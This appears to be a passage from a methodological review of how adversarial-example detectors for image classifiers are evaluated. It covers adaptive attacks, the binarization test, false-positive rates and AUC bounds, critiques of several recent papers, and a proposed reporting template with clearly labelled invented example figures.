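At ε = 0.01, SPAM stops either 46% or 1.2% of attempts, depending on the threshold. Both rates are worse than random flagging would achieve. At ε = 8/255, only RLT clearly beats random flagging at both false-positive rates.

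A stronger adaptive attack reduced RLT's detection rate at 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate from 33.7% to 20.7%, so about 79% of attempts evaded detection. The standard deviation over five runs was 8 points. Against static AutoAttack, the same detector had an AUC of 99.99%. That AUC implies a detection rate of at least 99.7% at a 5% false-positive rate, because a lower rate there would reduce the area under the curve too much. The paper acknowledges that the adaptive attack substantially stresses the detector.

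RLT did much better with a classifier trained on adversarial examples. At least 93.3% of adaptive attempts then failed at a 5% false-positive rate. Tramèr's check can put this figure in context. If the classifier labels a share a of clean images correctly, the robust accuracy with detection is at least

0.933 × a − 0.05.

This result implies a better classifier than the best one in the 2022 comparison, which reached 79%, only if the clean accuracy a is above about 90%. How much of the 93.3% is due to the detector depends on how the classifier performs without it under the same attack.

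RLT also stopped 97.6% of attempts by an attack that sent the classifier 1,000 queries per image. But that attack used only the classifier's outputs and didn't try to lower the detector's score, so this rate is weak evidence of how well RLT would stop an attacker who knows the detector.

### Testing whether the attack is strong enough

When an adaptive attack fails, either the defence is good or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a "binarization test" to tell these apart. It gives the attack a problem that definitely has a solution and checks whether the attack finds it. For each clean image, the test works as follows:

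1. Create many slightly altered copies well within distance ε, usually 999, and at least one at exactly ε.
2. Keep the classifier's inner layers, but train a new final layer to put the clean image and the nearby copies in one class and the copy at ε in the other.
3. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly. Otherwise, the copy at ε is an adversarial example by construction.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

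An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The test also includes random changes, because doing no better than random search is not evidence that an attack is effective.

An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the copy at ε must be one that the detector doesn't flag. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may flag very little in this artificial problem. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find an adversarial example that the detector does flag.

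Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, including three detectors set to a 5% false-positive rate. The original attack failed the test in 11 cases. Against one detector, ML-LOO, the original attack succeeded on 26% of images in the regular version of the test and 63% in the inverted one. A better attack, which scored 99% on the test, reduced the system's robust accuracy from the published 99% to below 12%.

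When an attack fails to break a defence, the evaluation must pass this test to be credible, but passing does not prove that the evaluation is sound. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the researchers had run a sound attack with the wrong labels and the other because the test was too easy. The test also needs changes for classifiers with an unusual final layer. Four of the improved attacks scored below 95%, but this does not count against them because they had already broken the defences they targeted.

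### A detector trained against adaptive attacks

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself. They copied the classifier and trained the copy, called the verifier, to give the attacked images their original labels. An image's score is one minus the verifier's probability for the class the classifier chose. The training also used "signatures" to help produce difficult examples. These are the typical patterns of activity inside the classifier for each class.

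The detector uses a separate threshold for each predicted class, set to target a 5% false-positive rate. The measured rates on test images were 5.1% to 5.6%. The table shows detection rates for successful adaptive attacks at false-positive rates of exactly 1% and 5%. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, usually 96×96 pixels.

| Dataset | PGD, 1% FPR | PGD, 5% FPR | C&W (L2), 1% FPR | C&W (L2), 5% FPR |
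|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 24.8% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 62.0% |

When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simpler detectors directly with PGD, none detected more than 2.4% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The verifier did clearly better but still missed more than half of the PGD attacks on every dataset. Its detection rates for two other L∞ attacks, which were not used in its training, were within about 1.5 percentage points of its rates for PGD.

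Under the L2 attack, by contrast, the detector flagged attacked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images less often than clean ones at a 5% false-positive rate, and only slightly more often at 1%. The budgets may explain why the detector did much better on STL-10. The L2 limit was 3.0 throughout. For a 32×32 colour image, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.7, so the L2 attacker could make much larger L2 changes than any the verifier had trained on. For a 96×96 image, the same L∞ budget allows an L2 change of up to 5.2, which is more than the L2 attacker's limit.

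Most of the improvement comes from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection worse. With them, 57.2% of successful PGD attacks got past the detector, compared with 51.1% without them.

Tramèr's formula gives a robust accuracy with detection of at least 100 − 5.6 − 57.2 − 7.0 = 30.2% for the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255, far below the 79% that would call for suspicion. But the attacks were all targeted, and the detector could do worse against an untargeted attacker, who can accept any wrong label.

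### Are static tests still useful?

One argument for static tests is that they can rule out bad detectors with little effort. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector that fails against an attacker who doesn't know about it will also fail against one who does. Six of the ten detectors they tested fell short against the static C&W attack.

Static attacks can also be realistic, for example when someone reuses images made to fool a similar classifier without knowing that this system has a detector. But this applies only if the attacker knows neither the detection method nor the trained detector. In the 2017 experiments, attackers who knew only the method trained their own copy of the detector and succeeded 98% of the time.

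The argument against reporting detection rates on static attacks, which aren't adapted to the detector, is that readers take a high rate as evidence of security. Tramèr and colleagues note that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. They recommend concentrating on adaptive attacks designed for the particular defence and moving static results to an appendix. They would keep the static results because these show whether a simple attack is enough to defeat the defence.

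## What a comparable report contains

After re-testing ten detectors in 2017, Carlini and Wagner made five recommendations to anyone proposing a new one: use a strong iterative attack, show that attackers who know about the detector also fail, report both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, test on more than MNIST, and release the source code. They wanted papers to give at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and preferably a full ROC curve. They said that most of the papers they had examined followed none of these recommendations. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because they could not get the code, even after asking for it.

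Their list doesn't cover some choices that can change a result by many percentage points, such as whether failed attacks count. Later work also added the stricter count over several attacks and the test of whether an adaptive attack is strong enough. A report that lets readers compare detectors would need these fields:

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Classifier and its accuracy on clean images | Unstable classifiers tend to give clean images higher scores |
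| Dataset, image size and classes | A result on ten ImageNet classes may not hold for all 1,000 |
| Clean images used to set the threshold, and those used for testing | Their number limits precision, and their source limits where the rate applies |
| Threshold rule | The threshold may depend on the attack, which an operator won't know |
| Measured false-positive rate, with an interval | It can be far from the target |
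| Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and at 0.1% if there are enough clean images | Different papers need a common operating point |
| Attack, norm, ε, pixel scale and success rate | A detection rate applies only to the attack and budget tested |
| Detection rate on successful attacks and on all attempts | The two differ widely when attacks often fail |
| Share of images on which the detector catches every successful attack | An attacker may need only one miss |
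| Detection rate under an adaptive attack, at the same threshold | Lowering the threshold for this test would hide extra false alarms |

### An invented example

All the figures in the next two tables are invented. Detector P flags an image when its score is above the 99th percentile of the scores on clean calibration images. For each dataset, every attack starts from the same 1,000 correctly labelled images. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

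| Detector P (invented) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.3% | 94.8% | 76.1% |
| Image size, classes | 28×28, 10 | 32×32, 10 | 224×224, 1,000 |
| Clean images for threshold / test | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 25,000 / 25,000 |
| Measured false-positive rate (95% interval) | 0.92% (0.7–1.2%) | 1.10% (0.8–1.4%) | 1.04% (0.9–1.2%) |
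| PGD: L∞ budget, success rate | 0.3, 90% | 8/255, 98% | 4/255, 99% |
| PGD: detection, successful / all attempts | 97.0% / 89.3% | 88.0% / 86.7% | 82.0% / 81.4% |
| C&W: L2 budget, success rate | 3.0, 80% | 0.5, 95% | 1.0, 97% |
| C&W: detection, successful / all attempts | 91.0% / 76.8% | 74.0% / 71.4% | 70.0% / 68.5% |
| Images with every successful attack caught | 90.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Adaptive PGD, same budget: detection, successful attacks | 60% | 20% | 15% |

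The last row shows that P misses most adaptive attacks on the two colour datasets. A reader who saw only the top detection rate for each dataset would think P catches 82% to 97% of attacks.

Suppose a second detector, Q, is tested on the same images. The table shows how many successful static C&W attacks each detector detects at three target false-positive rates.

| Target false-positive rate (invented results) | MNIST: P | MNIST: Q | CIFAR-10: P | CIFAR-10: Q | ImageNet: P | ImageNet: Q |
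|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 98% | 81% | 90% | 77% | 85% |
| 1% | 91% | 83% | 74% | 58% | 70% | 49% |
| 0.1% | – | – | – | – | 52% | 11% |

Q is better than P on every dataset at a 5% false-positive rate but worse on every dataset at 1%. A paper reporting only one of those rows would be accurate but give some operators the wrong ranking. The 0.1% results are missing for MNIST and CIFAR-10 because 0.1% of 5,000 clean images is only five.

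### Comparing two published detectors

If one detector has a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate than another in the same test, it is better at every false-positive rate between their two false-positive rates. Outside that range, the ranking is unknown. This applies to MagNet, which had the better rates when compared with SFAD for PGD on MNIST.

Suppose that detector A catches 80% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and detector B catches 90% at 3%. These figures don't show which detector is better. B's detection rate at 1% could be as high as 90%, and it needn't be lower than 30%, because an operator could ignore two thirds of B's flags at random, which would cut both rates to a third. A's 80% is inside that range. For Feature Squeezing on CIFAR-10, a single operating point of 84.53% detection at a false-positive rate of 4.93% gives a range of 22% to 85% at 1.28%,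 where Xu and colleagues measured 61.88%.

An AUC also limits the possible detection rate. If the detection rate is t at a false-positive rate of f, the area to the left of f is at most f × t. The area to the right is at least (1 − f) × t and at most 1 − f. Therefore

(AUC − (1 − f)) / f ≤ t ≤ AUC / (1 − f),

with t always between 0 and 1. An AUC of 0.99, for example, guarantees a detection rate of at least 80% at a 5% false-positive rate.

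These calculations work only if both detectors were tested under the same conditions. No formula can correct for a different classifier, dataset, attack or budget, or for including failed attacks in only one of the evaluations. If the conditions differ, the only remedy is to run both detectors on the same images, which is much easier if their code is public.

### What five recent papers report

The main CIFAR-10 test in *NeuroTrace* used 200 clean and 200 attacked images for each attack, so a 1% false-positive rate means flagging two clean images. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.1% to 3.6%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate for FGSM was 91.0%. The headline recall of 97.5% comes from a different threshold, where the precision of 96.06% implies a false-positive rate of 4%.

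The attacks could change pixels by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and none was adaptive. The results are therefore good evidence that the detector recognises large, non-adaptive changes at a low false-positive rate, but weak evidence about smaller or adaptive ones. For two attacks on malware classifiers, the paper lists an AUC of 100% and a detection rate of 0.0% at a 1% false-positive rate. A perfect AUC means that some threshold catches every attack with no false alarms, so the 0.0% figures can't be right. *NeuroTrace* attributes them to the shape of the ROC curve and advises readers to rely on the other measures.

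*NeuroTrace* compares its detector with an older one, CIGA, and reports a "detection rate" of 99.75% for its own detector against FGSM. The comparison probably uses accuracy, because the paper's other results for a detector trained on all the attacks give 99.75% as the accuracy and 99.50% as the recall. The comparison gives no false-positive rate for CIGA.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* describes SAEgis, a detector for models that take both images and text. SAEgis counts how many internal features associated with attacks an image activates. The paper sets its threshold on 100 clean development images, targeting a 2% false-positive rate. The test set has 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so readers can calculate the exact number of false alarms from precision and recall. The table shows one of the harder tests, where the detectors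 were set up on everyday photographs and tested on medical images. "Dense" is a simpler detector that uses the model's activity directly, and PIP uses the model's attention to irrelevant questions.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Calculated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one layer | 100% | 50.5% | 98% |
| Dense, several layers | 100% | 59.8% | 67% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 92% | 69.1% | 41% |
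| SAEgis, three layers | 97% | 88.1% | 13% |
| PIP | 89% | 97.8% | 2% |

All five had the same 2% target. The paper says its threshold rule flags at most 2% of clean samples, but this holds only for the development images. It attributes the 41% to the medical images activating more of the attack-related features even when unaltered. These results suggest that SAEgis detects these static attacks well on familiar kinds of image but needs a new threshold for unfamiliar ones. The three-layer version can't be ranked against PIP from this test because it has a higher detection rate and a higher false-positive rate.

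*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general text prompts and trains a small network on the pattern of similarities. The paper reports mainly AUC. Against static PGD on CIFAR-10, one version has an AUC of 98.87%, which guarantees a detection rate of at least 77% at a 5% false-positive rate but sets no minimum at 1%.

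In a separate experiment, they removed parts of the detector and reported both the AUC and the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate. The simplest version had an AUC of 94.69% and caught 74.10% of attacks. The full detector had an AUC of 98.70%, about four points higher, and caught 92.85% of attacks, nearly 19 points more.

When the attack also targeted the detector, the AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10 was 82.4%, compared with at most 74.1% for four older methods attacked in the same way. This is good evidence that the new score ranks images better under that attack. But an AUC of 82.4% is compatible with any detection rate from 0% to 87% at a 5% false-positive rate, so an operator can't tell how many attacks the detector would detect.

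*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) labels each image twice, each time using a different measure of its distance from a typical example of each class. The detector flags the image if the labels differ, so it has no threshold to adjust and only a single operating point. For PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the basic version has 965 false negatives among 5,000 attacked images and 260 false positives among 5,000 clean ones.

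Li and Shoukry define true and false positives unusually. They count an attacked image as a true positive if the system either flags it or labels it correctly, and a clean image as a false positive if the system either flags it or mislabels it. The false-negative rate, 19.3%, is therefore the share of attacks that succeed undetected. But the 5.2% for clean images includes labelling errors, so it is only an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. On Tiny-ImageNet, the corresponding figure is 44.1%, but the original classifier already mislabelled 42.1% of clean images, so false alarms may be a small part of the total.

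An extended version, KoALA+, has a recall of 97% for the same attack on CIFAR-10, but a detection rate of 71.26% in a comparison with other detectors. That comparison counts an image as detected only if the detector flags it after the attack and did not flag it before, which probably explains much of the gap. The comparison also lists a detection rate for Feature Squeezing of 100% for PGD and 5% for FGSM, but no false-positive rate, so it doesn't show which of the two detectors is better. On Tiny-ImageNet, the precision of 0.71 and F1 of 0.87 for KoALA+ can't both be right, because even perfect recall would give an F1 of only 0.83.

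Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across each CIFAR-10 image and measure how uncertain the classifier becomes. By default, their detector, SWM-AED, flags an image if its average uncertainty exceeds 0.1 bits, which is about the uncertainty of a prediction split 98.7% to 1.3% between two classes. A classifier that is less confident on clean images will cause more false alarms at the same threshold.

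Li and colleagues' main result is an accuracy above 62% in most cases and up to 96.5%. On a balanced test set, 96.5% would mean a false-positive rate of at most 7%, but 62% would allow anything from 0% to 76%. They used 1,800 clean images and 200 adversarial images from each of nine attacks, which is balanced overall. But if a test of one attack included all 1,800 clean images, a detector that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. These accuracies show that the score contains some information about attacks, but not whether the detector is usable.

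| | NeuroTrace | SAEgis | Response profiles | KoALA | SWM-AED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main figures | Detection at 1% FPR, AUC, accuracy | Precision, recall, F1 | AUC | Precision, recall, F1 | Accuracy |
| Threshold | Read from the ROC curve for the 1% figure | 2% target on 100 clean images | Chosen on validation images | None | 0.1 by default |
| Clean test images | 200 per attack in the main test | 100 | 15% of the images | 5,000 | 1,800 |
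| False-positive rate | 1%, based on two images | Can be calculated | 5%, in one experiment | Upper limit only | Wide limits from accuracy |
| Attacks | Six on images, static | Three, static | Five, plus tests aimed at the detector | FGSM, PGD, C&W, AutoAttack | Nine standard attacks |

These five papers are too few to show what is usual in the field. KoALA has the largest clean test set among them, but it is unclear what its counts mean, so a reader can calculate only an upper limit on its false-positive rate. A reader can calculate the exact rate for SAEgis, even though its clean test set is the smallest.

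### If a full report is too expensive

The main objection to a full report is the computing time it takes on ImageNet. At the speed of Xu and colleagues' slowest C&W attacks, attacking 1,000 photographs takes more than 55 hours, and each additional attack or classifier adds more.

This justifies attacking fewer photographs, but it usually doesn't justify using few clean ones. The response-profile detector needs about 30 milliseconds per image on a modern graphics processor, so scoring 10,000 clean images takes about five minutes. *NeuroTrace* may be an exception. It reports a processing time of 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in one place and 16 to 21 seconds in another. At 16 seconds per image, 10,000 images would take about 44 hours.

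A smaller report on ImageNet could contain:

- the classifier, its clean accuracy and the classes used;
- a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 5,000 clean photographs, with the number of false alarms on another 5,000;
- one strong static attack and one adaptive attack on the same 200 photographs, with the norm, budget and success rate of each;
- the detection rate for the successful attacks at that threshold.

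With 200 successful attacks, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell two similar detectors apart. Two hundred attacks are still enough to expose a serious weakness. If an adaptive attack gets past the detector on 190 of the 200 photographs, attacking another 800 would add little.

Tests at a 0.1% false-positive rate, more static attacks and additional classifiers can be added later. It takes almost no effort to publish the detector's score for every test image, along with whether the image was clean, successfully attacked or unsuccessfully attacked. Anyone can then draw the ROC curve, choose another false-positive rate or recalculate the detection rate with failed attacks included.
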